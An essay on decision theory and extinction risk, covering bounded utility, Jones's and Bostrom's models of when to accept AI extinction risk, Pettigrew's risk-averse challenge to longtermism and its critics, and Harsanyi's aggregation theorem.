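The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't require utility to be proportional to the number of lives. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the number of Earths. The bet is then worth 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, while keeping one Earth is worth 1, so she refuses. She is risk-averse in lives, in the economist's sense. She would refuse Cowen's odds even if her utility function were much less curved. If her utility were the number of Earths raised to the power 0.97, the bet would be worth just under 1.

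Square-root utility leads her to refuse the original bet, but Cowen could respond by raising the prize. A 51% chance of four Earths is worth 1.02 to her, compared with 1 for keeping the one she has, so she accepts. The same calculation applies each time the bet is repeated, so she keeps accepting, and after ten rounds the chance that anything is left is again 0.12%.

Bounded utility does protect her. Let the utility of x Earths be x/(x + 1), which is 0 for extinction, 0.5 for one Earth, and approaches 1 as Earths are added. She refuses a 51% chance of two Earths, which is worth only 0.34. She would accept a 51% chance of more than 50 Earths, but only once, because winning would raise her utility above 0.98, and a 51% chance of anything is worth less than 0.51.

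In general, if the upper limit on utility is k times the utility of the present world, no prize can justify a risk of extinction above 1 − 1/k. Here k is 2, so the limit is 50%. Ruth refuses any risk above 10% when A is the prize. For somebody who did the same for every prize, k would be 10/9.

### The price of a bound

A bound has odd consequences when the future is already very good. Suppose the same person has 1,000 Earths, so her utility is 1,000/1,001, or slightly above 0.999. She would refuse to trade them for a 99.9% chance of any larger number, even a trillion trillion Earths, because of the 0.1% chance of losing everything.

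*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that it is hard to avoid such refusals without accepting something at least as strange. In the paper's example, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives him 10 years with a probability of 99.9%. Next he offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the man holds a ticket for a number of years written as 1 followed by 50,000 zeros, with a probability of less than one in a billion trillion that it works, and he dies that night.

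In their terminology, a theory is reckless if it approves of every trade and also of the whole series. However large a sure benefit is, and however small a probability, a reckless theory prefers that probability of some sufficiently large finite benefit. A theory is timid if at some point it rejects a trade, however much the devil increases the prize and however little he reduces the probability. A theory that is neither violates transitivity, because it ranks each ticket above the one before but doesn't rank the last above the first. Under expected utility, a theory is timid if utility has an upper bound and reckless if it doesn't. Weighting outcomes by rank doesn't change this. If Nora's utility were proportional to the number of Earths, she too would accept a 51% chance of four.

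Timidity makes choices depend on things that nobody can affect. If the person whose utility is x/(x + 1) learns that more than 48 flourishing Earths exist in distant galaxies, she will now accept Cowen's original bet. Losing our Earth would lower her utility only slightly, because so many others would remain, and over such a small range her utility is almost a straight line. Tarsney found that background uncertainty could have a similar effect on small gambles, but here the background is certain and the gamble risks the death of everyone she knows. She could avoid this by counting only humanity, but Beckstead and Thomas doubt that distance makes a good life matter less.

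A bound on utility doesn't rule out favoring long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that its past was equally good, but can't exclude a conspiracy to hide past horrors. If the records are true, utility is already close to its upper limit, so a modest benefit to everybody alive adds almost nothing. A policy that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy is real, may therefore have higher expected utility than the benefit to everybody.

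They also argue against timidity directly. A timid theory might hold that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any larger number. Suppose a mechanism with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is changed so that, when it works, it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. That seems clearly better. The next change multiplies the larger number by ten again and lowers the smaller one to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the smaller number is zero, which leaves a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of lives. If each change is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, this final gamble is better than the original, so the timid verdict is wrong.

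Recklessness has its own problems. Given a reckless theory, one can build a version of the St. Petersburg gamble, which gives 2 units of utility with a chance of 1/2, 4 with a chance of 1/4, 8 with a chance of 1/8, and so on. Its expected utility is infinite, so it is better than every prize it could give. Someone who had played and won would always want to exchange the winnings for another play. A reckless chooser who thinks an infinite benefit is better than any finite one must also prefer any chance of the infinite benefit, however small, to the certainty of any finite benefit. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that he thought the theory became hard to apply when it involved infinities.

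Beckstead and Thomas also consider ignoring the extreme tails of a lottery except to break ties. This makes the probability threshold absurdly important. If the chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives falls just below the threshold, it is no better than a chance just above the threshold of creating a single life.

All of these theories have problems, but for most choices about humanity's future, the exotic cases matter less than how high the bound is. A person deciding whether to accept a 5% risk of extinction needs to know whether the best possible future is 2% better than the present one or twice as good. The economist Charles Jones has tried to estimate this from what people pay to avoid dying.

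### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers an AI that makes the economy grow very quickly but could kill everyone. In his first model, society chooses how many years, T, to run the AI. Consumption per person rises from c₀ to c₀·exp(gT), where g is the growth rate. The probability that humanity survives is exp(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction. Survivors consume the resulting amount forever, and death has a utility of 0.

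The utility of a year in which a person consumes c is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1.

Economists call this constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), because a person's willingness to stake a given percentage of their consumption doesn't depend on how rich they are. The parameter γ measures the curvature, so a higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster. The constant ū determines how much better it is to be alive than dead. If γ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks toward zero as consumption grows, so ū is also the upper limit on utility.

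Running the AI for one more year raises each survivor's utility by about g·c·u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of a little extra consumption. It also costs a probability δ of losing u(c). Society should therefore continue until

u(c) / (c·u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it from the amounts that Americans accept or pay for changes in their risk of dying, which put the value of a year of life at about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. He chooses ū to match this figure, so ū is 6 if γ is 1, and 7 if γ is 2.

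Suppose the AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The ratio g/δ is 10, so society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten times consumption. With logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years, in which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches 33%. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 times consumption, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. This reaches ten when consumption has risen by 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of about 4%.

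If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is only 5, which is below the present value of life, so society shouldn't run the AI at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures. Under logarithmic utility, switching from one figure to the other changes the answer from running the AI for 40 years to not running it, so the model can't be used for practical advice until somebody knows the risk quite precisely.

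Poorer people should accept more risk. Someone who consumes half the American average and has a γ of 2 values a year of life at only 2.5 times their yearly consumption (7c − 1, with c = 0.5). With a yearly extinction risk of 2%, they would run the AI for over five years and accept a total risk of about 10%, while the average American would accept none.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the moment when society adopts the AI. It also allows for ordinary growth of 2% a year without AI. The acceptable risk is the level at which adopting and refusing are equally good:

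δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI, if humanity survives).

Welfare is the sum of everyone's utility over time, discounted so that later years count for less. Jones considers growth of 10% a year and, as an extreme case, an immediate jump to infinite consumption. He also considers an AI that halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The acceptable risks are:

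| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The figures for infinite consumption are low because utility is bounded. When γ is 2, a year has a utility of 6 today and can never have more than 7. If the world would otherwise stay as it is today forever, a chance at unlimited wealth would therefore be worth an extinction risk of at most one in seven, or 14.3%. Ordinary growth would provide half of the gain anyway, once later years are discounted, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%. If unlimited wealth has a utility of 1 and extinction 0, the ordinary future has a utility of 0.929, slightly more than Ruth gives to B.

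With γ at 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses values above 1. His reaction is reasonable, but it means the choice of utility function rests partly on an intuition about extinction. The function's shape at enormous levels of wealth is also an extrapolation. Nobody's behavior today shows how much better life could be with a thousand times present consumption, which might buy experiences no one has imagined.

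### Why longer lives change the answer

With 10% growth and a γ of 2, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29.0%. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units". Both change how many years people live, while extra consumption only changes how good each year is, and the bound limits that gain.

His formulas let us separate the two effects. The extra growth alone justifies a risk of 4.9%, while halving the death rate alone would justify a risk of about 26%. Halving the death rate justifies more risk because a person who already has a utility of 6 a year gains at most 1 a year from unlimited wealth, but gains at least 6 from another year of life.

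High curvature in consumption is therefore a poor guide to how a person would gamble with lives. Jones's welfare function is proportional to the number of people. If the prize were a second Earth with as many people as the first, the planner in his model would accept Cowen's bet, even with a γ of 3. The planner would refuse it only if utility were also concave in the number of lives or years of life.

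### Bostrom on when to take the risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom does make utility concave in years of life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when it would be best for people now alive to launch an AI far more capable than humans. He compares the decision to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone now alive will otherwise die of something else. People have about 40 years left on average. If such an AI kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it raises life expectancy if

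(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the risk that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any risk below about 97%.

This calculation treats 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as 40. Bostrom doubts that people see their own lives this way, since few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. He therefore applies CRRA utility to quality-adjusted years of life, with a γ of 0.26, which he describes as typical of the health-economics literature. The utility of a life is then proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Doubling the length multiplies the utility by only 1.67, so a person should refuse the coin toss, even if the chance of doubling rose to Cowen's 51%.

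Even so, this curvature has little effect when the possible gain is so large. In the simple comparison, it lowers the limit on acceptable risk from 97% to about 93%. In Bostrom's fuller models, where waiting makes the AI safer, it leads to longer delays, and an immediate launch is best in fewer cases. The acceptable risk at launch falls only modestly.

The result would be different if utility were bounded. If n more years had a utility of n/(n + 40), no lifespan could be worth more than twice as much as 40 years, and the limit would fall to about 49%. Bostrom discusses a more extreme version, on which living much beyond 70 adds little. He agrees that it would justify considerably longer delays, but he rejects it because he thinks people who find it plausible are picturing the illness and loneliness that often come with old age, which a successful AI might prevent. That is a good objection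 to the claim that years beyond 70 add little, but it doesn't show that the thousandth year would be worth nearly as much as the fortieth, and no health survey could establish that either.

His models also include options that Jones leaves out. Society can wait while researchers make the AI safer, test it, and decide on the basis of the results. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. He therefore often finds it best to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He adds that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for instance by moving the work to less careful developers.

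### People who would otherwise never exist

Bostrom's model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who are alive now, so the loss from extinction is the rest of their lives and excludes the billions of people who would have lived later. When he posted the paper online, he emphasized that an overall judgment would have to include other factors, and said he had set aside an analysis that counts future generations.

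Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) shows how much this matters with a simpler model, which weighs the risk of launching an AI against the background risk of waiting. As Bostrom summarizes the result, it is best to wait until the proportional gain in safety from further delay falls to the background risk. Suppose that launching carries a 20% risk today and that research reduces this by a tenth each year. Another year would raise the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%.

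Someone who counts only existing people must weigh the risk from the AI against a death rate of about 2.5% a year, since existing people have 40 years left on average, and should launch almost at once. For someone who counts future people equally, new people replace those who die, so the relevant background risk is human extinction. If that risk is 0.1% a year, it is best to wait about 30 years, until the risk from the AI has fallen to around 1%. Both are risk-neutral, so their choices differ only because of whom they count.

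Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of extinction of a few percent. He worried that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk, which is consistent with Bostrom's much higher figures.

Jones includes future births but discounts them. With his main figures, the whole future counts only as much as 50 years of the present population's lives at constant utility. If the discount rate is lower, extinction is a greater loss. When γ is 2, the acceptable risk of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at the lower rate he tries, and it approaches zero as the discounting disappears.

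Jones finds the opposite if the AI also halves the death rate. At the same low discount rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because he holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. To show that the result doesn't depend on this faster growth, he gives another example in which a fixed number of people are born each year and live twice as long. A utilitarian planner would accept a risk of up to 50% for this. But the population doubles here too. If people had fewer children as they lived longer, and the population stayed the same size, the total number of years lived would be no higher, and by Jones's own formula the acceptable risk would go back to 3.1%.

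Cowen raised a similar point with Bankman-Fried in the same interview. He asked why a utilitarian who cares about total happiness would spend much on extending lives when replacing people through births is cheaper. Bankman-Fried agreed and said he didn't find life-extension research very compelling for that reason. Most people would probably care more than he did about whether those already alive go on living. Someone can reasonably value both longer lives for existing people and the existence of future generations, but none of these models determines how to weigh one against the other.

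Jones also acknowledges that, in his model, the death of 10% of the population is as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies. Many people think the second is worse, because it could end humanity, and they would accept less risk than his table implies. He leaves out spending on safety and the possibility of waiting until the AI is less dangerous. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to include progress in safety and growth that doesn't depend on AI. No outcome in these models is worse than extinction.

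Justifying a good deal of caution may not require settling the value of future people. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that counting future generations as some philosophers do would require governments to reduce extinction risk even when this demands extreme sacrifices from people now alive, a policy democratic governments can't adopt. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on reducing this risk than governments do.

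Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion. At the values of life he uses, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per head. In most of the cases he considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI, even if future generations count for nothing. How much more is justified depends on how effectively the money reduces the risk.

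## A donation that makes the best and the worst future more likely

Jones and Bostrom treat extinction as the worst thing that could happen, but many people would think it worse if humanity survived for a very long time in misery. Anything that makes humanity more likely to survive may also make such a future slightly more likely, and whether that is worth accepting can depend on a person's attitude to risk.

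The philosopher Richard Pettigrew built a model of this problem to challenge longtermism in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022). Longtermists hold that the most urgent global priorities are ensuring that humanity has a long future and that it goes well. They usually argue that this work has the highest expected value because so many people could live in the future. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that the view still holds under several plausible changes to its assumptions, including risk aversion. Pettigrew accepts the longtermists' account of what makes a future good, but replaces expected utility with Buchak's REU.

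### Three options and four futures

Someone with a large sum to give away can do one of three things:

- Keep the money, which leaves the chances of every future as they are.
- Give it to the Happy Future Fund, an imaginary charity that tries to prevent extinction and improve future lives.
- Give it to the Quiet End Foundation, an imaginary charity that tries to bring humanity to a peaceful and painless end.

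Pettigrew considers four futures. The last column gives their chances if the donor keeps the money.

| Future | What happens | Utility | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10 billion people at a time live extraordinarily good lives for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | Humanity lasts a billion years with mostly mediocre lives, or a shorter time with happier ones | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
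| Extinction | Humanity dies out within a century, after mediocre lives | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | 10 billion people at a time live in unremitting pain for a billion years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

One unit of utility is a year of one extraordinarily happy life. The miserable future is as bad as the happy one is good, because Pettigrew assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good. He also assumes that the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. Longtermists often assume something similar because human lives have improved so much over the past thousand years.

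The two donations change the chance of extinction by the same amount in opposite directions, and the chances of the other three futures change in proportion. Pettigrew calls this amount "one in ten thousand" but prints it as 1/10⁵, which is one in a hundred thousand. He must have calculated with the fraction, because he reports that a donation to the Happy Future Fund raises expected utility by about a billion units, and one in ten thousand would raise it by about ten billion. That donation therefore lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.999% and makes each of the other futures about 0.001% more likely than it was.

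A billion units is a lot for one donation. Pettigrew estimates that saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years of life, and those years would be less happy than the ones he counts as a full unit.

### How caution reverses the order

Suppose Nora accepts Pettigrew's utilities and keeps her risk function, r(p) = p². The next table shows how a donation to the Happy Future Fund changes the expected utility and her REU, in millions of units.

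| | Expected utility | Nora's REU |
|---|---|---|
| The happy future becomes more likely | +1,010 | +0.02 |
| The middling future becomes more likely | +1 | +2 |
| The miserable future becomes more likely | −10.1 | −20.2 |
| Total | +1,001 | −18.2 |

A donation to the Quiet End Foundation has the opposite effects. Someone who maximizes expected utility therefore ranks the Happy Future Fund first, keeping the money second and the Quiet End Foundation last, while Nora ranks them in the reverse order.

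Since her REU is the average utility of the worse of two independent draws, the happy future counts only if both draws produce it, which has a chance of 1 in 10 billion. The miserable future counts if either draw produces it, so its chance roughly doubles. Her caution doubles the weight of the extra chance of misery, but it divides the weight of the extra chance of happiness by 50,000. The order reverses mainly because she gives almost no weight to a small chance of an excellent future, and much less because she gives extra weight to a small chance of a terrible one.

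Someone less cautious than Nora can reach the same ranking. If r(p) = pᵏ, a small donation to the Happy Future Fund is an improvement only if, to a close approximation,

P(happy)ᵏ·U(happy) + P(happy or middling)ᵏ·U(middling) > P(miserable)·|U(miserable)|.

With Pettigrew's numbers, this becomes

10¹⁹⁻⁵ᵏ + 0.99ᵏ × 10¹¹ > 10¹².

The two sides are equal when k is about 1.41, or 1.40 if we leave out the middling future. Pettigrew says the reversal occurs when k is above 1.5. This is correct, but the threshold could be slightly lower.

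Someone with a k of 1.41 finds an even chance of 100 units or nothing as good as about 38 units for certain, compared with 50 for someone who is risk-neutral. Pettigrew thinks most people would allow you to prefer 30 units for certain, which requires a k above about 1.74. If each extra unit adds the same utility, anyone that cautious is well past the point of reversal. Someone whose utility is concave might also take the 30 units, but we could infer nothing about her k from that choice.

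### From a ranking to a moral claim

Pettigrew offers two ways to get from this ranking to what people ought to do. On the first, morality determines how good each future is, but you may apply your own attitude to risk. Nora then ought to give to the Quiet End Foundation, as should anyone else who is cautious enough, while a risk-neutral donor should give to the Happy Future Fund.

Pettigrew's other argument implies that everyone should donate to the Quiet End Foundation, whatever their own attitude to risk. When a choice might harm other people, he thinks you should combine their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the more cautious ones. He imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. They all care equally about reaching the summit and avoiding injury, but three would rather turn back and five would go on. The leader has no time to ask them, and Pettigrew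 thinks she should turn back. Most people are risk-averse, and he expects this to continue, so a donor choosing on behalf of future people would have to be cautious too.

In the published version of *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024), he presents the argument as a challenge to longtermism and doesn't recommend hastening extinction. He thinks both conclusions must be wrong, but he can't say which step is mistaken. The mistake might be measuring the worth of a future by total pleasure and pain, judging acts only by their consequences, or REU itself.

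Intuition doesn't clearly favor either REU or expected utility. Much of REU's appeal comes from choices like Allais's, in which a cautious preference seems reasonable to many people. Very few would think it reasonable to end humanity because of a 1-in-10-million chance of lasting misery, when a wonderful future is a hundred times as likely. If intuitions about Allais's choices count in favor of REU, this one should count against it. But expected utility has strange results too, since it can favor a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction over saving a million people today.

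### Whose caution the donor should use

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) doubt that a donor has to adopt other people's attitudes to risk. Your attitude to risk may simply be your judgment about how to pursue your goals. If so, someone who wants to promote your interests has little reason to follow it, unless they are your legal proxy or elected representative.

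Alternatively, your attitude to risk might help determine what is in your interest. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think this causes trouble when a choice affects several people. Suppose Ann and Bob both choose as Nora does in Allais's problem, and a government has to pick one of two policies.

| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy: Ann's benefit | small | small | small |
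| First policy: Bob's benefit | large | none | none |
| Second policy: Ann's benefit | large | none | small |
| Second policy: Bob's benefit | small | small | none |

Ann prefers the first policy because it gives her a small benefit for certain. Bob prefers it because he would rather have a 1% chance of a large benefit than a 2% chance of a small one. But in every column, the two policies give the same benefits, though the recipients can differ. An impartial government would presumably find the policies equally good, although both people affected prefer the first. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that people's attitudes to risk probably don't reflect their interests, at least if REU is the right account of rational preference.

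They also explain more simply why the leader of the climbers should turn back. She shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. This would allow a doctor to perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient is. Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid the operation, since the patient might be very cautious. The consent requirement would also rule out the Quiet End Foundation, because hardly anybody alive has agreed to the end of humanity.

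A further difficulty is that a choice can affect both who will exist and how cautious they will be. In one of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's examples, a parent can have a child now who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy and will grow up cautious. Or the parent can wait and have a different child, who is certain to have a satisfactory life but will grow up to love risk. Waiting is better by the cautious child's standards, and having a child now is better by the risk-loving child's standards. Whichever child the parent has, deferring to that child implies that the parent should have made the other choice.

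We could avoid this by judging each option by the risk attitudes of the people who would exist if it were chosen. But then a parent choosing where to live might have to pick the slightly less pleasant place, merely because children raised there like risk and would think better of their uncertain prospects. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Andreas Mogensen similarly argues that no known way of combining people's risk attitudes both gives acceptable results when the choice affects who exists and respects those attitudes when it doesn't.

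These examples are a serious problem for a general principle, but Pettigrew may not need one. If every population that might exist had a combined k above 1.41, they would all rank the two charities in the same order, and the donor could use any of their attitudes. Pettigrew suggests a similar reply himself. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think it unlikely that every possible population would be risk-averse, and they seem to be right, since nobody knows how people will feel about risk a million years from now. Pettigrew's argument that everyone should support the Quiet End Foundation is therefore weak. These objections don't affect his argument about donors who follow their own cautious attitudes, because it doesn't rely on anybody else's.

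### Other ways to prevent misery

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's most practical objection applies to those donors too. A donor who thinks avoiding a miserable future matters most can work on its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. Whatever the donor's attitude to risk, it is better to turn a chance of misery into a chance of a middling or happy future than into a chance of extinction.

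In Pettigrew's model, a donation to the Quiet End Foundation reduces the chance of the miserable future by about one part in 100,000 and raises Nora's REU by 18.2 million units. A charity that achieved the same reduction without making extinction more likely would raise her REU by 20.2 million. She should therefore prefer the second kind of charity if it is at least 90% as effective as the first at preventing misery.

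In practice it may be much more effective, because a peaceful end to humanity is hardly achievable. Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, admits that the movement would need everyone to comply and nobody to get pregnant by accident. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think that the remaining methods would be violent or painful. A war fought with terrible weapons, for instance, would cause suffering and damage the cooperation people need to build a better world. If some people survived, lasting misery might be more likely than before.

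This is a good reason for even a very cautious person not to hasten extinction. However, it doesn't restore the longtermist case for preventing extinction, because Nora still prefers keeping the money to supporting the Happy Future Fund. To change her mind, the fund would have to make misery less likely relative to the other futures.

Pettigrew tests a version in which both charities do this. Each charity multiplies the odds of a middling future relative to a miserable one by n, and the odds of a happy future relative to a miserable one by 2n. If k is 1.5, the Happy Future Fund overtakes the Quiet End Foundation almost at once as n increases. If k is 1.7, it does so when n is nearly 5. If k is 2, the Quiet End Foundation is still ahead when n is 9, but by the inequality above, it would fall behind when n is just under 10.

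Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also show that REU can give a cautious person a strange reason not to wait. Suppose there is a 70% chance that civilizations everywhere become utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30% chance that they all become dystopias, worth −100 each. For a single planet, Nora gives this gamble an REU of −2, so she would rather have no civilization there, which is worth 0. Humanity can die out now without affecting what happens on a second planet. Or it can wait for a technology that would let it prevent civilization from arising on the second planet before dying out itself. The technology has a 50% chance of being feasible.

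If humanity dies out now, the REU is −2. Waiting has an REU of −15.5, even though it only offers a chance to replace a gamble worth −2 with an outcome worth 0. Nora had the same problem with the coin toss between two lotteries she found equally good. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this result is a good reason to reject REU. The result at least shows that wanting to avoid great risks differs from wanting to prevent great suffering, which would be a reason to wait.

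### What the reversal depends on

Pettigrew checks whether his result holds under other assumptions. If k is at least 1.5, the initial chance of extinction doesn't affect the ranking, whether it is 1% or the one in six that the philosopher Toby Ord estimates. Counting animals or artificial minds doesn't help the longtermist either, since they could also be miserable. If counting them multiplies every utility by the same number, the ranking stays the same.

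Some goods might have no equally bad counterpart. A happy future would contain great art and science, and their absence from a miserable future might be neutral. Pettigrew reports that if k is 1.5, the order reverses again once such goods multiply the value of the happy future by more than 2.5, but that if k is 1.6, even a factor of 8 isn't enough. By the inequality above, the factors needed are about 2.9 and 9.

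Other changes matter much more. The table gives the value of k above which someone would rank the Quiet End Foundation first.

| Assumption | Order reverses at k of about |
|---|---|
| Pettigrew's numbers | 1.41 |
| Misery is ten times as bad | 1.20 |
| The chance of misery is 1 in 100 million | 1.94 |
| The chance of misery is 1 in a billion | 229 |
| The middling future is worth 10¹² | 1.75 |
| The middling future is worth 10¹³ | 229 |
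| The chance of happiness is 50% and of misery 0.5% | 7.7 |

The assumption that bliss and misery are symmetrical therefore matters little unless the actual asymmetry is large. If misery is more than about a hundred times as bad as bliss is good, a risk-neutral donor should choose the Quiet End Foundation too. Pettigrew mentions this possibility in an earlier paper, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), because some people think pain can be more intense than pleasure.

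The chance of misery matters more. If it is 1 in a billion, only someone with a k above about 229 would support the Quiet End Foundation. Such a person would value a 99% chance of 100 units at no more than 10 units. If the chance of misery is zero, nobody who follows REU would support the foundation, because the Happy Future Fund then only moves probability from the worst outcome to better ones.

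That probably explains why Buchak reached a different conclusion with the same theory. As Pettigrew recounts, she argued in a 2019 lecture that averting extinction should take priority over improving the health of living people, which should take priority over raising the chance of a wonderful future. If extinction is the worst possibility, caution is a reason to prevent it.

The value of the middling future matters just as much, and Pettigrew doesn't vary it separately. He sets it at 10¹¹, which equals ten very happy years for everyone, although this future stands for a billion years of mostly mediocre life. A mediocre year is then worth about a third of a second of very happy life. If it were worth half a minute, the middling future would be worth about 10¹³, and again only someone with a k of about 229 would choose the Quiet End Foundation. Because this future has a 99% chance of happening,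 even a small increase in its value matters a great deal to a cautious person.

In the last row of the table, happiness is still a hundred times as likely as misery, but both are much more likely than Pettigrew assumes. The order then reverses only for someone who values an even chance of 100 units at less than half a unit. A longtermist who thinks humanity has a good chance of flourishing can therefore be quite cautious and still want to prevent extinction.

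The shape of the risk function matters as well. Suppose a person's r(p) is 0.6p for probabilities up to 50% and 1.4p − 0.4 above that. She finds 30 units for certain as good as an even chance of 100 or nothing, as does someone whose risk function is pᵏ with k = 1.74. But she gives a tiny chance of the happy future 60% of its normal weight, whereas the power function reduces that weight to almost nothing. With Pettigrew's numbers, the Happy Future Fund raises her REU by almost 600 million units. An assistant therefore couldn't infer Nora's view of the two charities from her answers about even chances. It would have to ask about very small chances, where people's judgments are least reliable.

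### Adding other risks

The philosopher Orri Stefánsson argues in *Longtermism and social risk-taking* that taking a long view should make a cautious government more willing to take risks. Suppose a treatment is equally likely to lower a patient's well-being by one unit or raise it by two. A cautious doctor may refuse it, as Nora refused Tarsney's gamble with the same odds when she considered it on its own. But if the treatment is available to 100 patients and their results are independent, treating them all yields an average total gain of 50 units, with only a 0.04% chance of an overall loss. With r(p) = p², the REU of treating them all is about 41.5. A government that expects to make many such decisions should judge them together.

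He also discusses social experiments such as legalizing recreational drugs. If the policy turns out to be harmful, the government can end it, but if it works, many later generations benefit.

Neither consideration helps the Happy Future Fund much. When many people donate to it, they all change the chances of the same outcome, so good and bad results can't balance out as they do with 100 patients. Nobody can reverse extinction, and in Pettigrew's miserable future nobody manages to end the misery for a billion years.

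Independent risks elsewhere in the universe could affect Nora's choice, as Tarsney's work on background risk suggests. Suppose she also cares about lives on other planets, and that the total value of those lives follows a bell curve and is added to the value of humanity's future. If the standard deviation is above about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ units, which is less than 2% of the value of the long happy future, she prefers the Happy Future Fund. When one of her two draws contains the happy future, the other is almost certain to be the worse draw. The value of lives on other planets in that worse draw is, on average, higher than the lower of two such values would be. A small chance of the happy future therefore helps her even if only one draw contains it.

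Uncertainty about humanity's own future can have the opposite effect. Suppose the value of the middling future follows a very wide bell curve, so that it might be much better or much worse than nothing. Preventing extinction then exposes Nora to that uncertainty, and she supports it only if the average value of the middling future is more than about 30% of its standard deviation.

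## Choosing a future for people who differ about risk

Pettigrew's donor changes everyone's future, and other people may not share her attitude to risk. A government choosing between keeping B and gambling on A is in the same position. If the gamble carries a 30% risk of extinction, Ruth wants the government to keep B and Tom wants it to gamble, but they will both get the same future.

### Harsanyi's theorem

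The economist John Harsanyi proposed the best-known way of combining such preferences. In two papers, he built a theory of social welfare on von Neumann and Morgenstern's decision theory. According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, it took economists some time to see that these papers had given their field a new direction. The theorem appears in the second, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It has three premises:

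- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- Society's preferences, meaning the ranking that the government acts on, satisfy them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, apart from an arbitrary constant:

U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ.

If society also prefers a lottery whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative, the weights can all be positive.

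The proof uses independence for both individuals and society. By the third premise, society's utility for a lottery depends only on the expected utility it gives each person. B gives Ruth 0.9 and Tom 0.4, and extinction gives them both 0. Since Ruth and Tom satisfy independence, a coin toss between B and extinction gives each of them half as much as B does. Since society also satisfies independence, its utility for the toss is halfway between its utilities for B and extinction. So if we halve both people's utilities, we halve society's. The same holds for every other mixture of lotteries, and only a weighted sum has this property. The argument fails for Nora, because her REU for a coin toss between B and extinction is a quarter of her utility for B.

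If Ruth and Tom have equal weight, society's utility for B is 0.65 on a scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for A, so the government should accept any risk of extinction below 35%. Giving Tom all the weight would raise the limit to 60%, and giving it all to Ruth would lower it to 10%. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi thought we could compare different people's utilities by imagining ourselves in their places, with their tastes.

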